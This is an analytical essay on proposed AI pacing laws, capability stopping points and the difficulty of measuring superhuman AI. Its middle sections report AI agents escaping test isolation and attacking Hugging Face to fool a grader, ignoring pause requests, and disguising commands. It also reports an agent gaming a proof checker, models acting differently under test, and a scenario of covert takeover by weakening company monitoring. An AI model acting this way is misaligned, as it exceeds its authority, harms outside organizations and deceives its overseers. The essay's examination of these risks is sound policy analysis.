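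TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that pacing "can mean almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it". On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with some actual dates. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarizes its five parts:

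1. risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
2. independent testing, with government power to block models that are unsafe
3. outside evaluators working inside the companies
4. a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a more advanced one
5. safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the government could block training as well as releases. Together with the first item, this power closes the gap in Tegmark's requirement, because it applies before a model can do damage inside the company. The third item resembles the bank supervision that Ball favours. Amodei cites banking as a precedent but still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

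Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei says this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

### What a waiting period would do

The wait is meant to stop AI research from accelerating out of control, and a simple model shows when it would work. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with its current model's help. If a new model makes the work s times as fast, but can't help for the first W days, the next one takes

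W + (120 − W)/s days

| Wait | If the new model doubles the speed | If it makes the work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

A wait slows development little if AI help is modest, since the older model can keep working in the meantime. If the help is enormous, the wait largely determines the pace. A company with a 60-day wait couldn't complete more than about six model generations a year, however capable its models became.

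But six models a year would still be twice the original rate in this example, of one every 120 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar objection, telling TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from dramatically accelerating. Amodei may not expect more from a speed limit. In September, he wrote of slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", as Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported. People who think the next few generations of models could be catastrophic need a stronger rule.

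### Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, doubts that companies need a law to slow down. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "go ahead" and do it. He wrote that because their companies led the field, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He added that caution is good business, because a company could face huge claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

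Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, at least for six weeks. But a promise by Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't bind anyone else. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two leading companies might reasonably slow down a little on their own but want a law before slowing down much more.

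Sacks also calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would get rules that suit them. Big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would equal 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion and twice the revenue of one that earned $10 million. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints earlier remarks in which Sacks called approval before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

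The point about costs is a good reason to exempt small developers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier AI, so legislators could limit it to companies that spend heavily on research, as Ball suggests. The exemption would carry a risk, since buyers can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. Sacks and Ball also fear regulatory capture by different groups. Ball expects industries that AI threatens to make the rules too strict, while Sacks expects the AI giants to make them too expensive for competitors.

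### What "much stronger", "risky" and "safe" would have to mean

Amodei's proposals don't require a definition of superintelligence, but they do require other definitions, such as which models must wait before use. Anthropic applies its own 14-day wait to newly trained models that advance the frontier, and exempts work on safety. A regulator would have to decide how large an advance counts. As with "material improvement" in the British bill, small steps could escape the rule unless the regulator compared each version with a fixed reference, such as the last one that completed a wait. A continuously trained model might never count as new. The safety exemption is also hard to apply, because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

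Legislators have tried to define "risky" with numbers. Under a draft bill that Anthropic supports, the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. An outside evaluator would report it, and a federal judge would decide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. These numbers make the size of the harm clear, but the judge would also have to decide how likely it must be, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people and a one-in-three chance are both risks.

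The bill is also much weaker than the proposal in Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes the essay, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did not try to do what the essay describes. He wants someone to write a bill that does, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

The hardest part may be deciding what counts as "safe". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough, and expects that a company could easily meet the formal requirements without taking them seriously. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

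Their argument applies most strongly where the government must prove danger before it can act. If the developer must prove safety, the same ignorance leads to a refusal, provided the examiners admit it. This is the main practical difference between a licence and a ban on superintelligence. A vague definition of superintelligence tends to help the developer under a ban, because a prosecutor has to show that the system meets it, while a vague standard of safety tends to hurt a developer who needs a licence and can't be sure of satisfying it. Tegmark's scheme and Anthropic's bill both avoid defining superintelligence, but they would treat a system that nobody understands in opposite ways.

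Even this approach may require comparing AI with people. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies share limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans and prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, VandeHei and Allen reported. A regulator who adopted that plan would need ways to measure AI against people and to test its safety.

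## Whether AI could be dangerous before it is better at nearly everything

A ban on AI that is better than people at nearly everything would not protect them from a system that needed only a few abilities to do terrible damage. Supporters of an earlier stopping point think such systems are likely. Their case often mixes three claims:

- AI with a narrow skill can cause great harm.
- AI with a narrow skill can cause loss of control.
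- AI can do these things without people directing it.

These claims need different evidence and would justify different laws. If terrorists used AI to make a virus, the harm could be enormous even though the AI had done what they told it to do. A government worried only about this kind of misuse might restrict who can use the AI. If it feared AI that ignored everyone's instructions, it would have to worry even when the developer was the one running it.

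### How a few skills could be enough

A gap in AI's abilities is reassuring only if a dangerous AI would need the missing ability. People are unusually good at recognizing faces, for instance, but an AI that couldn't do this might still shut down a government's computers. People could remain better than AI at many things, none of which would help them in a contest for power.

An AI may be able to make up for lacking an ability that looks necessary. Deep Blue was probably worse than Kasparov at judging a chess position, but it examined about 200 million positions a second. An AI with poor judgment about research ideas might try all of them, if doing so took few enough resources.

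The board game Go offers some support to both sides. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat one of the best Go programs in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a blind spot that another program had found. The Go program had been stronger than any professional despite this weakness, so it didn't need to be good at every part of the game to surpass them. But once people knew about the weakness, they could use it to win. A similar weakness in a dangerous AI would help only if people found it in time, and they might not get repeated attempts to exploit it.

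### Why taking control might require breadth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter in a struggle for power: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He suspected that a machine would need general intelligence to be overwhelmingly good at any of them. If so, the dangerous skills would arrive along with most others, and a ban on AI that is better than humans at nearly everything might still come in time. The AI of 2026 is some evidence against his view, because models that are excellent at hacking still don't meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work.

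An AI may find it harder to keep control than to take it. If it shut down a country's power stations, it might also cut off the electricity to its own data centres. It would need a supply of chips, someone to make repairs, and a way to resist the people trying to stop it. Skill at breaking into computers doesn't provide any of these, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power.

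METR's Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, takes the opposite view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. A commenter replied by listing possible mechanisms for a takeover, including superhuman persuasion, an independent industrial base, a robot coup and biological or nuclear threats, and thought most of them would not be available within six months.

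Cotra's route to a takeover avoids many of those requirements. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company within six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models. People would keep supplying chips and electricity because they wouldn't know anything was wrong. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents might come to control how it built AI, and by then governments and armies might depend on its systems.

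This answers the objection about supplies but partly supports the case for breadth, because the models that finish the takeover in Cotra's account are more capable than the ones that start it, and might by then be better than people at nearly everything. But a ban that took effect only at that point could come too late, because the company's own records of its models' abilities might no longer be trustworthy. Her "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement, and each step after the first is still speculation.

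### The test on a hardened network

The best evidence about a single dangerous skill concerns hacking. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, helped review its defences.

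Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike earlier AISI tests, this one had no planted way in, so the models had to work out their own methods. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
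| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network in April, but succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

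GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time against this network under the same conditions. Because every run attacked the same network, the test is much stronger evidence of how reliable the model is than of how many other networks it could break into.

The conditions also favoured the attacker in several ways:

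- AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection was running, but no security staff were watching or responding.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The setup error means the test mostly measured what an attacker could do after getting partway in. Other differences from a real company probably made the task harder. The network was small and had no old equipment or careless employees, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh said it may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organization.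 He also thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts, so even a method that rarely succeeds could harm many organizations. Haigh expects openly released models to have similar abilities during 2027, and anyone who downloads one could try to remove its safeguards.

OpenAI already has a threshold for this skill that doesn't compare AI with people. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A test on one simulated network can't show that a model meets the first condition, but what AISI saw is close to the second. A legislator could borrow such a threshold without deciding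 whether the model was also good at law or poetry.

The test therefore strongly supports the claim that a narrow skill can cause great harm. It provides little evidence about loss of control, because nobody was fighting back, and none about whether AI would attack without direction, because AISI chose the target and goal.

Ordinary crime already shows some of the harm. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that a late November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the Prime Minister linked to AI tools, had kept millions of claimants out of many online services for a fifth day. The government hasn't said who was responsible. According to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, Richard Horne, who runs the National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI had not invented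 new ways to attack but could exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at unprecedented scale and speed. If he is right, much of the harm depends on how well organizations maintain their computers.

### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether AI would do damage without being told to. All of them happened during hacking tests with reduced safeguards, but people were more to blame for some than for others.

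| Agents | How they reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in July | They broke through the controls meant to isolate them | They entered Hugging Face's systems and other outside services |
| Anthropic's, from April | A testing partner's environment was connected by mistake | They entered the systems of three organizations |
| Meta's, disclosed in August | A testing firm's mistake | One model changed another company's internal systems |
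| Mostly Anthropic's, in an AISI test in July | AISI gave them access deliberately | They took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations |

OpenAI's case is the most serious. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Most of them had already got the answers to their exercises by cheating, but believed that the automated marker would check how. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the marker, although early reports said they wanted the answers.

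In fact the marker made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents can evidently combine great technical skill with a basic misunderstanding of their own situation, which fits the argument that AI may be dangerous while it is still poor at other things.

Anthropic's and Meta's cases involved much more human error. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It had told its models to attack made-up targets, but the test environment was connected to the internet, and one target had the same name as a real company. A model took several hundred rows of that company's data, according to KPCW's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to cheat. Tom's Guide's *AI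 agents are going rogue* reported that Meta blamed the same testing firm, Irregular, for its incident and said that its model had not escaped from confinement. Google has acknowledged a similar incident.

Better-sealed tests would probably have prevented all of these mistakes. But most commercial AI is connected to the internet, as Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies* points out, so confinement can't be the main protection once a model is on sale.

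In AISI's own test, agents took actions the testers had not sanctioned in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled this. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve malicious code. So at least one agent combined hacking with attempted persuasion, one of the additional skills a takeover might need.

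Experts at IBM interpret the incidents less dramatically in *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. They say the models were aggressively pursuing assigned goals under unusual conditions and did not spontaneously decide to attack. They are right that people had given the models offensive tasks and weakened their safeguards, which explains most of what happened in the Anthropic and Meta cases. It doesn't fully explain OpenAI's case, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them went ahead after noting that doing so might be unauthorized.

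In December 2025, a few months before the first of these incidents, AISI reported that none of the models it tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The incidents have made that finding out of date, and they support the claim that AI can do real damage to outsiders without anyone directing it to, at least when people have set it a hacking task. It is less clear whether it would do so during ordinary work, and newer models don't all behave better. Anthropic said its latest model stopped when it recognized that it had reached the real internet, but AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

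The incidents are weaker evidence for loss of control. OpenAI's agents were active for 11 days before a security alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting the tests down, and an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access as early as May. This was a serious failure of oversight, but once the company understood what was happening, it could stop the agents and lock away the model. The agents also coordinated poorly, getting in one another's way and sometimes ignoring requests to pause. More worryingly, Cotra reports that agents had disguised one command as another in about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined. They meant to fool the automated marker, but the same trick could fool a human investigator.

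### Biological misuse

Biology may be the clearest case where AI could cause harm without people losing control of it. A person could start a pandemic with help from an AI that always followed instructions and was useless at most other things.

The evidence on biology is older and less direct than the evidence on hacking. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests covering more than 30 systems. Models beat researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models have improved a great deal since. Still, making and spreading a dangerous virus takes much more than knowing a lot of biology or completing a laboratory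 procedure.

A made-up example shows why such results are hard to interpret. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 30 percent chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all five is about 0.24 percent. If AI doubles the chance at every stage, the overall chance rises to 7.8 percent, or 32 times as much. But if AI doesn't help with one stage, and the novice has a 1 percent chance of getting through it, the overall chance can't exceed 1 percent, however good the AI is at the rest. Tests of separate stages can't establish how much AI raises the chance of completing the project unless someone also knows which stage is the hardest.

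Safeguards may reduce the danger but are hard to make permanent. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly released protein models worked, but that further training might undo the effect. Such a protein model could be far worse than people at nearly everything and still justify strict limits. Narrow AI could therefore plausibly cause great harm in biology, though the evidence is much weaker than for hacking. Better evidence would come from a trial in which novices, some with AI and some without, attempted a harmless stand-in for the whole process.

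### What would show whether control could be lost

RAND, an American research institute, recommends judging AI capabilities by whether they change existing risks, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Judging that balance means looking at how well defenders can use AI, as well as how skilled attackers are. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with its own AI models. Anthropic's models refused to help with its defence because of their safeguards, so it used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

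AISI plans to improve Zero Energy by strengthening its isolation and by starting some attacks outside the network and others inside. That will show how much the setup error mattered, but a test of loss of control would also need defenders. Testers could give a model a foothold in a sealed copy of an AI company's network and tell a skilled security team that it was there. The team would have its own AI tools and several weeks to remove the model. The model should be excellent at hacking but clearly worse than people at strategy and persuasion.

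If good teams removed such a model from the network every time, the case that AI needs broad ability to be dangerous would be much stronger. If the model kept its hold on the network despite their efforts, a narrow skill would be enough for at least a local loss of control, and it would be very hard to defend a stopping point set at superiority in nearly everything. That still wouldn't show that the model could keep control of a whole country, which would also require electricity, repairs and people willing to cooperate. To learn whether the model would try to take control without being told to, testers would have to give it harmless office work with its normal safeguards on and see whether it set up a hidden foothold.

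## Whether a stopping point could be recognised in time and held

A stopping point is useful only if people can tell when AI is close to it and can then keep AI from passing it. Both are difficult when the stopping point is defined by comparison with people. Testers can't mark answers in the usual way once AI knows more than they do, and a system no better than a human expert can still outdo experts if its owner runs thousands of fast copies.

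### Marking an AI that knows more than the markers

Experts usually supply the answers for tests of difficult skills. They agree on what each scan shows or what each exam question requires, and testers count how often the AI gives the same answer. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the risk researcher David Manheim argues that this works only while the experts are better than the AI.

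His example is chess. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster. Testers could have asked grandmasters to grade its moves, and for decades such grades would have ranked chess programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s the method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters liked were not always the ones that won. Ten years later the programs were better than any person, so a bad grade might have meant only that the grandmaster hadn't understood the move.

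The same could happen in medicine. If a panel of radiologists finds 90 of the 100 cancers in a set of 1,000 scans, and its verdicts become the answer key, a program that copies the panel scores 100 percent. A program that finds all 100 cancers scores only 99 percent, because the ten that the panel missed are counted as false alarms. Manheim points out that the panel's mistakes might emerge when those patients developed cancers that people could see, but he doubts that anyone would check.

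He is gloomier about treatment, because he thinks doctors would reject a prescription they believed was wrong and never learn that it was right. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers can randomly assign patients to the AI's plan or the doctor's and compare the results, even if nobody understands the AI's plan. But such a trial needs doctors who are willing to follow that plan, and it can take years, so a regulator would have to wait to learn whether AI had overtaken the best doctors.

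Limits on performance can also hide an AI's lead over people, as the cap on scores does in *A Definition of AGI*. Manheim's example is self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. Because they obey the same speed limits as people, nobody knows whether they would still be safer if they drove much faster.

These problems are worse for a high stopping point than for a low one. Experts can mark AI's work reasonably well until AI is about as good as they are. A rule that stopped AI at the level of a competent professional could therefore rely on better evidence than one that let AI continue until it was far better than everyone.

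### Contests and checkable answers

Nobody actually measures chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade them, because the programs can play each other. Ratings come from results, and a player who leads by d rating points should on average score this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 percent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent. Leads also add up. If one program scores 91 percent against the world champion and a second program scores 91 percent against the first, the second is rated 800 points above the champion, even if the two have never played. We know from contests between programs, as Manheim notes, that they didn't pull far ahead of the best human players until about a decade after Deep Blue.

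Adding up players' leads over one another assumes that their strengths all lie on one scale. The Go program that was stronger than any professional but kept losing to an amateur shows that they don't always. Contests could still measure some of the abilities that worry supporters of a halt. For example, testers could set AI attackers against AI defenders on a computer network and rate both. It is hard to see how contests could measure skill at running a hospital or giving legal advice, where success isn't a matter of beating an opponent.

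Another substitute is to use problems whose answers anyone can check. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, so the mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can do some things no mathematician had managed, though not how large its lead is. To estimate that, a regulator would also need to know which problems AI had tried and failed to solve, and companies have little reason to publish a list of failures. Genewein and colleagues add that open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, give feedback so rarely that tests based on them are slow and noisy. They consider it an unsolved problem to design a practical test of general ability above the human level.

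Automatic checking can also go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A tester who only counted solved problems would have concluded that the agents had become much better at mathematics. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott. This suggests that AI might help to catch this kind of cheating if testers gave it a way to report what it found.

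### How many people, and which ones

Recognising a stopping point near the human level depends heavily on the quality of the human baseline. A claim that AI is "better than experts" means little without details of who the experts were and how they were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

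One of Anthropic's experiments shows how small a human baseline can be. Claude agents and human researchers worked on an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model well with only a weaker one to teach it. They scored themselves by the share of the performance gap between the two models that they recovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two people recovered 23 percent in a week. The agents did about four times as well, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*.

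Two people are too few to represent a profession. If testers recruited two researchers at random, the chance that at least one was in the top tenth of the field would be only 19 percent. They would need 22 people to raise that chance to 90 percent, and 230 for the same chance of including someone from the top hundredth. A law that referred to the best human experts would therefore need either very large baselines or a reliable way to find those experts beforehand.

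Comparing AI agents with people becomes more expensive as the agents take on longer jobs, because people have to do longer jobs too. One problem in METR's test, speeding up a tool for testing trading software, took programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. If an expert costs $15,000 a month, timing three experts on each of 30 month-long tasks would cost $1.35 million. Developers might also release a better model before the experts had finished.

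### Abilities that a test can miss

A low score may reflect poor testing rather than a weak model. Models do better with clearer instructions, more time, or access to search and other software. Genewein and colleagues write that giving a model useful material while it works is a "very potent" way of raising its general abilities. A test therefore measures a model together with whatever the testers gave it.

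A test can also miss an ability if it gives the model only one attempt. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail most such tests. But if its attempts are independent and a computer can recognize a correct answer, 100 attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of finding one. Companies can run far more attempts than outsiders can. In Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford is quoted as guessing that companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as members of the public do.

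It is therefore much easier to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than to prove that it lacks one. A regulator could treat every test score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and set the legal limit some way below the level it considered dangerous. It could also retest old models whenever better tools appeared, but if the developer had already released the weights, a bad result would come too late to withdraw the model.

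Models sometimes also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. According to a summary by PulseAugur, this was among the concerns in METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. The effect is most serious for rules based on loss of control or proof of safety, because these require evidence that a model behaves well, not only evidence of what it can do. Monitoring models during ordinary work would help, because they would be less likely to treat the situation as a test, but that evidence becomes available only after a company has started using the model.

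### Whether ability can be predicted before training

Rules based on ability would be much easier to enforce if developers could predict what a planned model would be able to do, and to some extent they can. Genewein and colleagues say that formulas called scaling laws, which relate performance to computing power, have predicted improvements very well over limited ranges, although simple versions sometimes fail.

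Trends can also change abruptly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. A forecast that extended the earlier trend for two years would have predicted about half of the progress that followed. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Counting the operations used in training wouldn't necessarily have given warning of recent gains in AI ability. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the year's large gains had come mostly without larger training runs. The best systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 percent to about 25 percent since January.

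Several recent forecasts were too low:

- CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models of 2025 reached the task lengths predicted for them one to three months early.
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before, according to Zvi. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the figure for that company at about two.
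- AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to pass its hardest hacking test, and two did.

These cases may not be typical, since people pay more attention to forecasts that miss a danger than to forecasts that exaggerate one. But the AISI case also suggests that an overall score is easier to predict than a particular ability. Someone might correctly predict that the next model would gain five points on an index and still not know whether it could break into a well-defended network.

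Even a rough forecast can be useful if the rule leaves enough room for error. The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. If governments needed a year to agree on a halt and enforce it, AI would by then manage tasks eight times as long. To stop AI at tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours), they would have to start the process when AI could manage 21-hour tasks. At the older pace, they could wait until it managed 51-hour tasks. But METR's figures become unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could use its current tests to tell when AI had reached either level.

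### Ten thousand copies of an expert

Even if governments recognized the right moment and agreed to hold AI at the level of a good human expert, a company could run many copies, and each might work faster than a person. If 10,000 copies worked at ten times human speed, they would do 100,000 expert-years of work every year, where an expert-year is the work one expert does in a year. The standard in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence is roughly the work 20,000 experts would do in ten years, or 200,000 expert-years, so the copies would do half of that in one year.

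| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Expert-years per year | Time to do 200,000 expert-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Same | 10,000 | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 10 times | 100,000 | 2 years |
| 20,000 | 10 times | 200,000 | 1 year |
| 30,000 | 10 times | 300,000 | 8 months |

These numbers of copies are realistic. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, though they weren't experts at everything and weren't all working on one problem. A tenfold speed is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a copy can run all the time. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copy would need to be only about 2.3 times as fast per hour to do ten times as much work in a year.

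A company can also add copies of an AI much faster than a country can train scientists. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate as it did in the 1970s. They think a company could run about 20 times as many AI systems doing research within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

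But expert-years measure only the amount of work. They leave out coordination, originality and the time that experiments take.

Copies of one model tend to reason alike, which makes them easy to coordinate but also means they may all miss the same idea. Suppose a problem needs an insight that each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having. If 10,000 researchers work independently, the chance that at least one has it is 63 percent, but if 10,000 copies reason identically, the chance is still 1 in 10,000. Real copies fall between these cases because their instructions and the material they read can differ. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar models gain from working together.

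They also consider whether AI trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. They suggest that a model trained on everything written before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If AI is limited in this way, extra copies would speed up work within existing ideas but wouldn't produce new ones. The construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence against a strict version of this claim, though inventing a mathematical construction is a smaller step than inventing the concept of force.

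Waiting for experiments may be the firmest limit. If a share f of a project's time goes on things that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. With f at one half and s at 10, the project goes 1.8 times as fast, and no number of copies could make it go more than twice as fast. A drug trial that follows patients for five years will take five years however clever its designers are. Even experiments on a computer take time to run, and they compete for chips with the AI researchers who want the results.

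The effects of a ban on AI above expert level would therefore vary widely by field. In mathematics and programming, where experiments matter little, a company could outdo large human organizations while obeying the rule. In medicine it might gain much less. To keep AI below the level of human organizations in every field, governments would also have to limit the number and speed of the copies, as Aguirre's cap on operations per second would.

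### AI that does AI research

Copies of an expert-level AI system could also do AI research. Unless a halt stopped that research too, they might design systems that exceeded that level.

Anthropic has tried to measure how far this has gone. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint explains the method. Anthropic examined internal records, such as messages on the work platform Slack, and placed the work on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI:

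- At level 0, AI plays no part.
- At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI works without people.

More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries a risk.

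The 26 percent share may include work that nobody did before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog observed of such measures that AI changes what work a company does. If people kept doing all 74 of their usual tasks and agents added 26 that nobody had thought worth doing, AI would lead 26 percent of the work without having replaced anybody. The share also can't explain a large increase in speed. By the formula above, if the 26 percent took no time and nothing else changed, all the work together would go only 1.35 times as fast.

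METR found a larger effect than that. Its researchers examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, which would explain how the effect could be larger than one would expect from the 26 percent.

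METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. METR's Thomas Kwa has similarly said that faster coding need not speed up research as much when other steps hold it up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying that details of what drove the speed-up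 might help others go faster.

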